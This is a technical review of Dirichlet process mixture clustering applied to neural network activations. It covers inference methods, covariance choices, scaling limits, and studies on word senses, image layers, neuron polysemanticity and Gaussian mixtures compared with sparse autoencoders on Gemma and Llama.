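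Fitting stops when a lower bound on the probability of the data no longer rises. By then, many components usually have almost no vectors assigned to them, and the researcher counts the remaining components.

The count can never exceed the cap, T. Bleier observes in *Truncation-free Hybrid Inference for DPMM* that the cap often brings back the need to choose a number of clusters, which these models were meant to avoid. A high cap does little harm if α is small. With α = 3,100 and a cap of 500, however, the prior gives the last component about 85 per cent of the total weight on average.

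Dinari and colleagues compared their sampler with scikit-learn, a Python library that fits this model by variational inference. On 125,000 data points from 100 image classes, with a cap of 500 clusters, scikit-learn returned all 500. Their sampler returned 96.8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 18 between runs. Yet scikit-learn scored slightly higher on normalised mutual information, which measures how well clusters match known classes. A good match with known classes is therefore weak evidence that the number of clusters is right.

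Some variational methods have no fixed cap on the number of components. Wang and Blei, in *Truncation-free Stochastic Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, let the number change during fitting. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, describe a method that goes through the data once and adds a new component only if its share in the current item is above a threshold, so the researcher has to choose the threshold instead of the cap.

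Variational results also depend on where the optimisation starts. Pal, Mimoun and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Dirichlet Process Mixture Models with Unknown Concentration and Adaptive Covariance*, run their method from several random starts and keep the best fit. They also point out that the usual method updates α using all T components, including empty ones, so α and the assignments can imply different numbers of clusters. Their method updates α using only the components that have vectors assigned to them.

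### DP-means, the hard-clustering limit

DP-means is a simpler algorithm that resembles k-means but can open new clusters. It can be derived from the Dirichlet process mixture by giving every component the same spherical covariance σ²I and letting σ shrink towards zero. The fit of cluster k to an activation vector x is then proportional to exp(−‖x − μₖ‖²/2σ²). If α shrinks at a matching rate, the weight of a new cluster becomes exp(−λ/2σ²) for some constant λ. In the limit, x joins the cluster with the nearest mean if the squared distance to that mean is less than λ, and otherwise opens a new cluster. Cluster sizes no longer affect the assignment.

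This leaves a deterministic rule. A vector joins the nearest cluster if the squared distance to its centre is at most λ, and otherwise starts a new cluster. After each pass, the algorithm moves every centre to the average of its vectors. In the worked case, the centres are 0 and 4 (cluster B), so the squared distances from 2.5 are 6.25 and 2.25. The point joins B if λ = 3 and starts a new cluster if λ = 2.

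The threshold λ replaces α, and it is in the units of the data: doubling every activation means that λ has to be four times as large. Each step of DP-means lowers, or at least does not raise, the sum

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖² + λK,

where μ(i) is the centre of vector i's cluster and K is the number of clusters. But the algorithm can stop far from the minimum. Take a million numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with λ = 0.25. Starting from one cluster centred at 0.5, no number is more than 0.5 away, so the algorithm stops with one cluster and a sum of about 83,000. Dividing the interval into 87 equal clusters would give about 33, close to the lowest possible value. For 100 million numbers the best choice would be about 400 clusters, even though the data contain no separate groups at all.

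### From many partitions to one

Unlike DP-means, which returns a single partition, a Gibbs sampler returns thousands. Their labels can't be meaningfully averaged, because the cluster labelled 1 in one partition may be labelled 2 in another. Researchers instead compute Pᵢⱼ, the proportion of partitions in which vectors i and j share a cluster, and then look for one partition that agrees well with these proportions.

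The summary can have a different number of clusters from the samples. Suppose there are ten vectors and ten sampled partitions, and each partition puts a different vector on its own and the other nine together. Every sample has two clusters, but any two vectors are together in eight of the ten samples, so the best summary puts all ten vectors in one cluster. Small clusters can disappear from a summary in this way if their members change from sample to sample.

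Summaries can also add clusters. A common criterion, Binder's loss, counts the pairs of vectors on which two partitions disagree, and the summary is the partition that minimises the average count over the samples. Suppose a vector lies between three large clusters and is assigned to each in a third of the samples. It then shares a cluster with any given member of the three in only a third of the samples, so the average count is lowest when the summary puts the vector in a cluster of its own, even though it was not alone in any sample.

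Chaumeny and colleagues compared ten combinations of criterion and search method on measurements of 10 genes in 3,005 mouse cells, which biologists sort into seven types. For one Dirichlet process mixture with full covariances, the samples most often had 8 clusters, but the summaries had between 8 and 36. Binder's loss with a particular form of hierarchical clustering gave 36. Summaries based on variation of information, which measures how much knowing one partition tells us about another, had 8 or 9 clusters. On one simulated dataset of 10,000 points from four Gaussians, one summary had 161 clusters, while variation of information gave four. A reported count is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the summary method.

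Size is also a problem for activation vectors, because a million of them form about 500 billion pairs. One option is to use a single sampled partition, but it will include any small extra clusters in that sample. Another is to summarise only a random subset of the vectors, but this can miss rare groups.

### What to cluster and how to prepare it

Researchers can get the vectors to cluster from a network in several ways. The most direct is to take one activation vector per token from a chosen layer. Frequent words then contribute many vectors and may get their own clusters. Averaging the vectors over a whole text gives one vector per text, which is better for finding topics than grammatical patterns.

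To count the meanings of a single polysemantic neuron, it makes sense to collect the inputs that activate it strongly and cluster the layer's full activation vectors for those inputs. The neuron's own output is only one number per input, so it can't distinguish two unrelated concepts that activate the neuron equally strongly.

A third option is to cluster the directions in an SAE's dictionary to find families of similar features. The number of items is then the dictionary width, which the researcher chose. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior rises from about 10 for 16,384 directions to about 14 for 524,288. Each direction counts once, however often its feature is active, so the number of clusters is not comparable with one from token vectors.

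Scale also affects the count. If we double all the numbers in the worked case but keep the variance and the base distribution the same, the probability of a new cluster rises from 0.23 to 0.31 and that of A falls below 0.001. In *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025) divided each vector by its length, so that only its direction mattered. They got these 384-dimensional vectors by running small patches of medical images through DINOv2, an image network trained on ordinary pictures. They allowed at most 500 components and ignored any whose weight fell below one in a million, which left roughly 120 to 150.

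Whitening, another kind of scaling, rotates and stretches the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Linderman and colleagues whitened their vectors and then rotated them again to make the average covariance within a class diagonal, which again required class labels. Whitening makes no difference to a model with full covariances if its prior is rotated and stretched along with the data, but it can matter a lot for a model with spherical or diagonal covariances.

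Most researchers also reduce the number of dimensions, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Dinari and colleagues kept 64 dimensions for the image data with 100 classes, and 32 for two simpler image datasets. Fitting the model takes much less computation after PCA, but PCA may discard the one direction that separates a rare concept from everything else. A rare concept contributes little to the total variance, even if it shifts its own vectors a long way.

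### The shape of a cluster

A full covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. For 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models, this is 8,390,656 entries per cluster. Chamroukhi and colleagues divide a covariance into volume, orientation and shape. Restricting some of these gives simpler models.

| Covariance | Free entries at d = 4,096 | Clusters it can describe |
|---|---|---|
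| Spherical | 1 per cluster | Equal spread in all directions |
| Diagonal | 4,096 per cluster | Different spread along each axis, no correlations |
| Ten main directions plus a diagonal | about 45,000 per cluster | A few correlated directions |
| Shared full | 8,390,656 in total | Any ellipsoid, the same for all clusters |
| Full | 8,390,656 per cluster | Any ellipsoid |

Mixtures with a few main directions per cluster are called mixtures of factor analyzers. With full covariances, any cluster with at most 4,096 vectors has directions in which its members don't vary, so the estimated spread in those directions comes entirely from the prior.

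Linderman and colleagues tested several forms of the model on 768-dimensional vectors from 1,000 known image classes. The model with one shared covariance put 80.4 per cent of test images in the right class, against 76.8 per cent for the model with a separate full covariance for each class. Separate covariances were the more realistic choice, since the covariances of the classes differed by more than chance would explain. They also measured how well each model could recognise images from unfamiliar but similar classes, which is close to deciding whether to open a new cluster. Separate full covariances scored 70.7, a shared covariance 79.3, and separate diagonal covariances with a common scale factor 81.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

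However, simpler covariances can raise the count. On the mouse cells, Chaumeny and colleagues found that the most frequent number of clusters rose from 8 with full covariances to 18 with diagonal ones. A diagonal component can't represent a correlation between two genes, so the model covers one slanted cloud of points with several components.

A shared covariance may also do worse when the clusters are unknown. Pal and colleagues compared eight covariance models on simulated data with two clusters that had the same covariance. The model that estimated a shared full covariance recovered the clusters poorly, while models with separate covariances did better. This may be because the model has to estimate the covariance and the clusters together, and a covariance that is too wide can cover both clusters.

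The strength of the prior can change the count too. Pal and colleagues clustered 72 leukaemia samples by the activity of 2,194 genes and found three clusters, which closely matched the three known subtypes. With a weaker prior on the covariances they found four, one of which contained a single patient. They argue that this patient's sample is intermediate between two subtypes, but the data alone were not enough to choose between three clusters and four.

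### How far current methods scale

Dinari and colleagues tested their sampler on simulated Gaussian data with up to a million points, 128 dimensions and 32 clusters. With full covariances, the computation per iteration is proportional to N × K × d², where N is the number of points, K the number of clusters and d the number of dimensions. Their fastest version was on average 5.3 times as fast as scikit-learn, and at most 35 times as fast. With a million points and more than four dimensions, scikit-learn was so slow that they capped its number of clusters at the true number.

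Activation data can be much larger than this. Running the sampler on 100 million vectors of 2,304 dimensions with 32,000 clusters would take about 32 million times as much work per iteration as the largest of these tests. Diagonal covariances reduce that factor to about 14,000, because the work then grows with d instead of d². The vectors alone would take up over 900 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The sampler has worked on data with 20,000 dimensions, but that data was word counts from 11,314 documents, and the components were not Gaussian and needed no covariance matrix.

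The computation needed for Pal and colleagues' variational method grows in proportion to the number of vectors and to the square of the dimension. For 100 points in 100 dimensions, the method was about a thousand times as fast as a sampler that often had not converged after 1,000 iterations. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2026) still describes sampling as computationally demanding and potentially slow to converge, and presents variational inference as the scalable alternative. With either approach, clustering a whole layer of a language model will probably require fewer vectors, fewer dimensions or simpler covariances, any of which can change the number of clusters.

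## What Dirichlet process clustering has found in neural networks

Researchers have fitted Dirichlet process mixtures to word vectors, layers of image networks and single neurons. No published study appears to have fitted one to a language model's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. So there is no inferred cluster count for, say, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the evidence about how such counts behave comes from other kinds of data.

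### Counting the senses of a word

Before today's language models, networks such as Skip-gram learned one vector for each word, so "apple" had the same vector whether it meant the fruit or the company. Skip-gram adjusts a word's vector until it predicts the surrounding words well. *Breaking Sticks and Ambiguities with Adaptive Skip-gram* (Bartunov, Osokin and colleagues, 2015) gave each word one vector per sense and used a Dirichlet process to infer the number of senses. Its model, AdaGram, calculates the probability of each sense for each occurrence of a word from the stick-breaking weights and how well the sense predicts the neighbouring words. Each component is therefore a distribution over neighbouring words, and there is no covariance to choose.

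They trained AdaGram on 990 million tokens of Wikipedia with several values of α, allowing at most 30 senses per word. The table shows the number of senses learned for two words, next to the number expected under the prior alone for a word that occurs 100,000 times.

| α | Senses of "light" | Senses of "core" | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.075 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5 | 2.2 |

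At α = 0.075, the second sense of "light" is the military one, as in light armour. At 0.1, the military sense splits into light troops and light vehicles, the physical sense also splits, and a sense for light rail appears. Some of these are useful distinctions, but others look like duplicates. "Fox" has four senses at α = 0.1, and the nearest words to two of them suggest that both refer to the television network.

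Bartunov and colleagues evaluated AdaGram at different values of α in three ways, and the best value was different each time. The senses were easiest to interpret at 0.1, the model predicted new Wikipedia text best at 0.25, and its senses agreed best with those on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages at 0.15, which gave words about two senses on average. Even at 0.15, the agreement was weak. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, AdaGram scored 0.286 on test words from Wikipedia and between 0.06 and 0.10 on three older datasets with senses from dictionaries and similar sources.

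Inferring the number of senses did help, though. Two models that gave every word three senses scored 0.160 and 0.194 on the Wikipedia test. The method of inferring the number also mattered. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (2015) describes a simpler rule, which adds a new sense whenever the existing ones fit an occurrence too poorly. With this rule, the model scored at most 0.163, compared with 0.194 when it used three senses per word.

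AdaGram also found more senses for more frequent words. The prior predicts this, because its expected number of senses grows logarithmically with the number of times a word occurs. But frequent words may well have more meanings too, and the fit can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, built a similar model on the Chinese restaurant process and tested whether separate vectors for each sense of a word were useful to other networks. The separate vectors helped with some tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, but lengthening ordinary word vectors from 50 to 100 numbers helped about as much. Li and Jurafsky suspect that a single vector contains a mixture of the word's senses, and that a network using that vector can extract the relevant sense. If so, a word's vector can represent several concepts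 without a separate cluster for each.

### Why a small change in α can matter so much

The jump from two senses of "light" to six is surprising. Under the seating rule, raising α from 0.075 to 0.1 raises the weight of a new group by only a third. However, AdaGram uses variational inference, which weights component k by exp(E[log πₖ]), and the average of a logarithm depends heavily on the smallest values that πₖ might take. If the first component holds all n items, the formulas for the stick fractions give the next component a weight of about

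0.56 e^(−1/α) / n,

whereas the seating rule gives a new group α/n. At α = 0.1, the variational weight is about 4,000 times smaller than the weight from the seating rule. Going from 0.075 to 0.1 multiplies it by 28, and going from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies it by 22,000.

This probably explains much of the sensitivity. AdaGram starts with every occurrence of a word in one sense, so a second sense has to overcome this penalty before it can grow. For α above about 1, the factor e^(−1/α) changes slowly and the sensitivity largely disappears. But people who want few clusters often choose an α of 0.1 or 0.2, where two similar values can give very different fits.

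### Clusters in the layers of an image network

Malmgren-Hansen, Nielsen and Engholm (2017), in *Analyzing Learned Convnet Features with Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Models*, applied the same kind of inference to VGG, a 16-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran the network on 165 microscope images of stained gland tissue to see whether its features would still be useful on images very different from its training photographs. They clustered each layer separately with scikit-learn, using at most 50 components.

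Most of VGG's layers produce a vector for every position in the image. At layer 2, one image gives 224 × 224 = 50,176 vectors of 64 numbers each. In the paper's example, deeper layers had fewer clusters, and by layer 10 the non-background clusters seemed to mark the positions of cells.

VGG's deeper layers may yield fewer clusters because the network shrinks the image as it goes, rather than because they carry fewer concepts. By layer 10, only 28 × 28 = 784 positions remain. With α = 0.2, which Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues found to work well, this alone lowers the prior mean from 3.2 clusters to 2.4, and a smaller sample also gives less evidence for splitting a cluster. The researchers also rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10, and scale affects the count. A fair comparison of layers would need, at a minimum, the same number of vectors from each.

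Layer 14 gives one vector for the whole image, so here they clustered all 165 images together. With α = 0.1 they found seven clusters:

- Two large clusters held 156 of the images. One was 74.4 per cent benign and the other 92.9 per cent malignant.
- Three clusters held a single benign image each.
- One cluster held two benign images from the same patient.
- One cluster held four malignant images from another patient.

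Five of the seven clusters together contain only nine images, and two of those five correspond to a patient rather than to anything about the disease. A researcher who ignored clusters with fewer than five images would report two clusters instead of seven.

With α = 0.2, the first large cluster contained only 27 images, all benign, and the malignant share of the second fell to 64 per cent. Under the seating rule, the change in α would only double the weight of a new cluster, but by the formula above the variational weight rises about 150-fold. The fit's random starting point may also have contributed, since the paper describes only one result for each α. Someone looking for a "benign tissue" concept in this layer would find a clean cluster with α = 0.2 and a mixed one with the other setting.

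### Tests against a known number of classes

*DeepDPM* (Ronen, Finder and Freifeld, 2022) clustered image features from datasets whose classes are known, so unlike the two studies above, it had a correct number of clusters to compare with. For the largest tests, the features came from a network trained on unlabeled images.

DeepDPM trains a small network to assign each vector a degree of membership in each cluster. Every few passes through the data, the method proposes splitting or merging clusters and accepts or rejects each proposal as a split-merge sampler does. It uses a very small α and a weak prior on the Gaussians so that the data has the most influence on the number of clusters.

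The table shows the average number of clusters for 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sampler is an earlier version of the one by Dinari and colleagues. Accuracy is the share of images in the right group when each cluster is matched with at most one class.

| Method | Clusters, balanced classes | Accuracy, balanced classes | Clusters, unbalanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
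| Variational inference | 46.2 | 55% | 46.4 |
| Sampler | 72.0 | 57% | 70.3 |
| DeepDPM | 52.0 | 64% | 43.7 |

All three methods fit a Dirichlet process mixture to the same features, but their cluster counts range from 46 to 72. Each method's count varied by only a few clusters between runs, so consistent counts from one method are little evidence that another method would give a similar count.

A method can find close to 50 clusters without recovering the 50 classes, because splitting some classes and merging others can cancel out in the count. DeepDPM came within two of the right number on the balanced data but put more than a third of the images in the wrong group. Variational inference was off by only four clusters and the sampler by 22, yet the sampler was slightly more accurate.

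On all of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, DeepDPM started from 200 clusters and ended with 707. Its accuracy was only 25 per cent. Having too few clusters explains only part of the low accuracy, because 707 perfect clusters would have given about 71 per cent.

The starting number of clusters had a modest influence on the final number. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with ten classes, DeepDPM ended with an average of 10.7 clusters when it started from 3, 11.7 when it started from 10, and 14 when it started from 30. Ronen and colleagues describe the method as robust to the starting number. That seems fair compared with methods that keep the number fixed, but the average was still about 30 per cent higher when DeepDPM started from 30 than from 3.

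We should probably expect worse results for a language model. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so it is reasonable to assign each image to one group, but this doesn't suit tokens that carry several concepts at once. Even for photographs, the number of classes is only a rough standard for judging the number of groups found. If the features of one class form two separate groups, such as a dog's face and a dog seen from a distance, a method that finds both will seem to have overcounted.

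### Scoring single neurons

*DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar, listed by ICML in 2026) measures how polysemantic a neuron is. It fits one Dirichlet process mixture per neuron and combines the number of components with the average distance between all pairs of components. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that don't overlap.

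The resulting index is sensible for ranking neurons, because extra components that nearly coincide add little to the score, but it can't be used to count concepts. If a neuron's score is simply the number of components times their average divergence, four components that overlap a lot can score the same as two that don't overlap at all.

On artificial data with a known degree of polysemanticity, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with that degree and did better than seven alternatives. Gupta and Kumar also tested it on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. Networks trained on this task tend to represent numbers as waves, so researchers can work out which frequencies each neuron responds to independently of the index. The correlation on this task was only 0.255.

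If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.755 means the index puts two randomly chosen neurons in the right order about 78 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.255, it does so about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The second correlation is highly significant (p < 10⁻⁸), but a sample of about 500 neurons is enough to make even a correlation this weak that significant.

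The gap suggests that the index succeeds on artificial data largely because the data suit the clustering model. Counting clumps works if each concept produces its own clump of activations. But a wave varies smoothly, so the number of clumps a neuron produces needn't match the number of frequencies it responds to. The frequencies may also be a poor measure of polysemanticity, which would partly explain the low score. Still, of the two tests, only the one on the arithmetic transformer used a network that learned its own features, so I would give the lower figure more weight when applying the index to a language model.

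Across six architectures, neurons in language models scored on average 0.8 standard deviations higher on the index than neurons in vision models, so a random language neuron would outscore a random vision neuron about 71 per cent of the time. Language neurons may respond to more concepts, or their activations may just have a shape that takes more Gaussians to fit. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

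The Dirichlet process itself contributes little to the index. Removing it lowered the correlation on artificial data by only 0.040 to 0.045. The index's practical benefit has also been small so far. Gupta and Kumar used it to divide a fixed SAE budget between neurons, and the SAE then explained one percentage point more of the variance in the most polysemantic quarter of neurons.

An earlier index by the same researchers, described in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025), used k-means instead. For each neuron in an image network, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and ran them through CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space. They then split the patches into two to five clusters, so a neuron could not have just one.

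To check that the clusters were real, they compared the separation between them before and after rotating all the vectors together. A rotation preserves every distance, so the separation should be the same whether or not the neuron has distinct groups. The other two parts of the index, which compare the clusters with image labels and with text descriptions, don't have this problem. An index based on a Dirichlet process mixture at least allows a neuron to have a single cluster. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues also choose the number of clusters for each neuron automatically, in both convolutional and transformer image networks.

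### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The mixture can be useful even when nobody needs a count. Linderman and colleagues used it to flag images that don't belong to any class a network knows. With the known classes as clusters, they calculated how likely a new image was to open another one. From the seating rule, the odds that a vector x belongs to a known cluster are

Σₖ nₖ p(x | cluster k) / (α p(x)).

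Here α divides the odds for every image by the same amount, so changing α affects how many images the method flags but not how it ranks them by unfamiliarity. The benchmark scores depend only on this ranking, so unlike the counts above, they don't depend on α.

The calculation turns out to be close to a method that people in this field already used. The squared Mahalanobis distance from x to a cluster with mean μ and covariance C is

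(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ),

which measures distance relative to the cluster's own spread. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, a vector 3 units away in the first direction counts as no further than a vector 1 unit away in the second. The relative Mahalanobis score takes the distance from x to the centre of all the data, using the overall covariance, and subtracts the distance to the nearest class, using a covariance shared by all classes. A low score means that x doesn't fit any class much better than it fits the data as a whole.

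The two methods are similar because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The log of p(x | cluster k) / p(x) is therefore roughly half the relative score for that class, plus a constant. Linderman and colleagues proved that the two scores stay close if the classes are equally large, share a covariance, have enough examples and are compact compared with the distances between them. The scores can still differ by up to about log K for K classes, because the mixture sums the evidence from all classes while the Mahalanobis score uses only the best one. For 1,000 classes the difference can reach about 6.9, but only if all the classes fit about equally well.

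In practice the two were almost the same. The table gives benchmark scores, where 50 again means chance. "Near" images are unfamiliar but resemble the training data, and "far" images differ more from it. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 88.4 | 91.8 | 75.8 | 86.3 |
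| Relative Mahalanobis score | 89.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| Mixture, shared covariance | 89.8 | 92.4 | 79.3 | 92.7 |
| Mixture, separate full covariances | 90.6 | 93.5 | 70.7 | 86.3 |

Giving each class its own covariance helped on CIFAR-10 but did badly on ImageNet. Linderman and colleagues suspected that the high dimension of the ImageNet vectors was the cause. When they reduced the vectors with PCA, the model with full covariances stopped getting better at spotting unfamiliar images beyond about 128 dimensions.

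So the probability of a new cluster is informative on real activations, at least when the existing clusters are correct. But those clusters came from labels, and the unfamiliar images never formed clusters of their own. The results don't show how many clusters the same model would have found without labels.

### The closest work on language models

Two studies did something close to fitting a Dirichlet process to a language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used activations from layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, averaged over each sentence of the model's reasoning. The researchers took 25,000 of these vectors, reduced them from 2,880 to 100 dimensions and ran k-means with the number of clusters set to 12 in advance. They also tried HDBSCAN, which groups vectors in dense regions and can leave others unclustered. It left out 77.1 per cent of the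 vectors.

A Dirichlet process mixture can't leave data unassigned, so it would have to put the remaining three-quarters either in a few very broad clusters or in many small ones. Density is hard to estimate in 100 dimensions, so this is only weak evidence that the groups aren't there. But it suggests that a count for this layer could depend a lot on the cluster width assumed in the prior.

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) estimates the number of clusters from the data. The researchers used a single linear rule to model how a language model's hidden state changes as it reasons, which captured about half of the variance. They reduced the rule's errors to 40 dimensions, fitted Gaussian mixtures to them, and chose the number of components with standard criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. Four components scored best. They describe different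 ways the state moves from one step to the next, so their number isn't a count of the concepts the state contains.

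## Large Gaussian mixtures and sparse autoencoders on the same language models

Researchers have also clustered the residual streams of language models with methods other than the Dirichlet process mixture. Some of these methods need the number of clusters in advance, and others derive it from a threshold on distance or density. The studies offer some evidence on whether clusters correspond to concepts and whether the data favour one number of clusters over another.

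### How a mixture of factor analyzers describes a vector

The largest Gaussian mixtures for language models are those of Shafran and colleagues. Each component is a factor analyzer, a Gaussian that describes a vector as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the component's mean, or centroid. The ten columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which the component spreads, z holds ten random coordinates along them, and ε is noise that is independent across dimensions. The covariance is therefore Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all components share.

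To decompose an activation vector x, the method finds the component k most likely to have produced it, then the ten coordinates z that best explain the difference x − μₖ. The reconstruction is the centroid μₖ plus a local offset Wₖz, whereas an SAE adds up many features. Rotating the ten columns of Wₖ within the subspace they span leaves the covariance unchanged, so the data determine the subspace but not the individual directions. The ten directions therefore don't correspond to ten concepts.

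Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 of these mixtures, each with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components. They fitted one of each size at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, about a third and two thirds of the way through each model. Gradient descent adjusted the means, directions and weights to make the 100 million training vectors as probable as possible. This objective has no penalty for extra components, so it can't determine how many to use. Even with the number fixed, starting from random means gave a worse fit than starting from k-means centres.

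### Broad themes and single tokens

Some components cover a broad theme and others little more than one word. One component in Llama covers films and fiction, and its directions separate fantasy, television series and spy stories. Another covers the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from government committees. To see how common each kind was, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of components based on typical contexts for each. Three people also labelled 29 of the components, and they agreed with each other and with GPT-5-mini on all 29.

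The share of narrow components rose with the total number in both models. It rose a lot in Gemma, while most of Llama's components were still broad when there were 32,000. The same preset number therefore gives different kinds of cluster in different models. An inferred number could at least differ between the models, but the clusters might represent mostly words in one and mostly themes in the other, so the model with more clusters would not necessarily have more concepts.

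The labellers could also answer that a component had no pattern, but they rarely did, even though the largest mixtures had 32 times as many components as the smallest. Checking whether clusters make sense therefore helps little in choosing how many to use.

Neighbouring components often share a theme. GPT-5-mini compared each of 670 components from the 8,000-component mixtures with the three whose centroids were closest. It found at least one neighbour with the same theme for 61 per cent of them, at least two for 36 per cent, and all three for 20 per cent. One neighbourhood covers emotions, with separate components for happiness, surprise and other feelings. A researcher could count these as several concepts or as one. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the count would depend largely on the cluster width that the prior assumes.

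### Does the fit level off?

If a layer had about 8,000 natural clusters, the fit should improve quickly up to 8,000 components and slowly after that. Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error of reconstruction on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The k-means rows show the error when each vector is replaced with its nearest centre. The SAEs have about 65,000 features for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

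| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 1,000 clusters | 1.530 | 7.629 | 0.086 |
| k-means, 32,000 clusters | 1.104 | 5.966 | 0.066 |
| Mixture, 1,000 components | 1.098 | 5.430 | 0.064 |
| Mixture, 8,000 components | 0.896 | 4.678 | 0.051 |
| Mixture, 32,000 components | 0.800 | 4.477 | 0.045 |
| SAE | 0.592 | 4.595 | 0.038 |

Shafran and colleagues see diminishing returns beyond 8,000 components, but the range from 1,000 to 8,000 covers three doublings and the range from 8,000 to 32,000 only two. Each doubling reduced the error by about 6.6 per cent in the lower range and 5.5 per cent in the upper one at Gemma's layer 6, and by 7.3 and 6.1 per cent at Llama's layer 22. The reduction per doubling shrank clearly only at Gemma's layer 18, from 4.8 to 2.2 per cent. The other two layers show little sign of a natural number of components near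 8,000.

A rough calculation suggests that a Dirichlet process mixture would not stop at 8,000 components either. If the errors at Gemma's layer 6 behave like Gaussian noise of equal size in all 2,304 dimensions, going from 8,000 to 32,000 components raises the log density of each vector by about

(2,304/2) × ln(0.896/0.800) ≈ 130.

Splitting every cluster into four equal parts lowers the log of the prior probability by only about ln 4 ≈ 1.4 per vector. The main limit on the number of clusters would be the roughly 25,000 parameters needed to describe each new component's centroid and directions. With more data, the model can estimate these parameters for more components, so the inferred count would probably depend on the sample size.

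The shape of the clusters matters just as much. A mixture of 1,000 factor analyzers has a slightly lower error than 32,000 k-means clusters at all three layers. Someone who chose the number of clusters to reach a given accuracy could therefore get either 1,000 or 32,000 for the same vectors, depending only on whether the clusters can stretch in ten directions.

Shafran and colleagues report lower error for SAEs than for mixtures in all but two settings, although they write that SAEs did better in every setting. The largest mixture did slightly better than SAEs at Gemma's layer 18, and all three mixtures did much better at Llama's layer 8, with errors of 0.004 to 0.005 against 0.023 for SAEs.

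### Are clusters easier to understand than features?

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each rebuilt vector a person could interpret. They took 50 activation vectors for each method, broke each into parts, and labelled every part as interpretable or not. A vector's score is the total length of its interpretable parts divided by the total length of all its parts. The mixtures averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29.

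The labelling differed between the two methods, though, in ways that probably favour the mixture:

- For an SAE feature, a language model judged whether an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public website, fitted the context. A feature with a poor description would count as uninterpretable even if it had a clear meaning.
- For the mixture's local offset, graduate students looked at the ten vectors with the closest coordinates in the same component and the ten with the most distant ones. They had to find a concept that the close group shared and the distant group mostly lacked.

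The score also ignores whatever the rebuilt vector leaves out, so a method that recovered only the topic of a sentence could score 1. A mixture always has two parts per vector, however many components it has, so the score doesn't help determine the right number of components.

An informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the same test for clusters and features. It used k-means to group a million activation vectors from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then to split every cluster in two over five successive rounds, giving 2,048 clusters. Some splits were meaningful, such as one that divided a cluster of nouns into physical things and social or abstract ones. But "is", "was" and "are" ended up on both sides of a split in the verbs.

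A language model then received two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. It picked the single-cluster set about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent in the same test for SAE features and 50 per cent for guessing. However, the snippets were the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature. They were chosen from about 161,000 examples for a first-level cluster but only about 39 for an SAE feature, so the SAE sets included many weak examples.

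The judge was nearly perfect with 64 clusters and only slightly better with 2,048. Like the labels for the Gaussian components, this test can't distinguish a good number of clusters from one 32 times as large.

### Finding and changing what the model uses

A cluster could make sense to people without playing any part in the model's computation. To test whether it does play a part, researchers change part of an activation vector and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark with four target variables: a place's continent, country and language, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table shows accuracy for Gemma-2-2B. DAS uses labelled examples to learn where each variable is in the activations.

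| Variable | SAE | Mixture | Mixture, centroids only | One factor analyzer | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | same as mixture | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | same as mixture | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | same as mixture | 67.7 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 35.0 | 92.0 |

The mixture beats the SAE on all four, but the results for places are not evidence for clusters, since a single Gaussian does just as well. Answer position, by contrast, does require several components. It also requires the directions within them, since accuracy falls from 80 to 39 when only the centroids are available. A count of clusters would therefore miss this variable, even if the count were correct.

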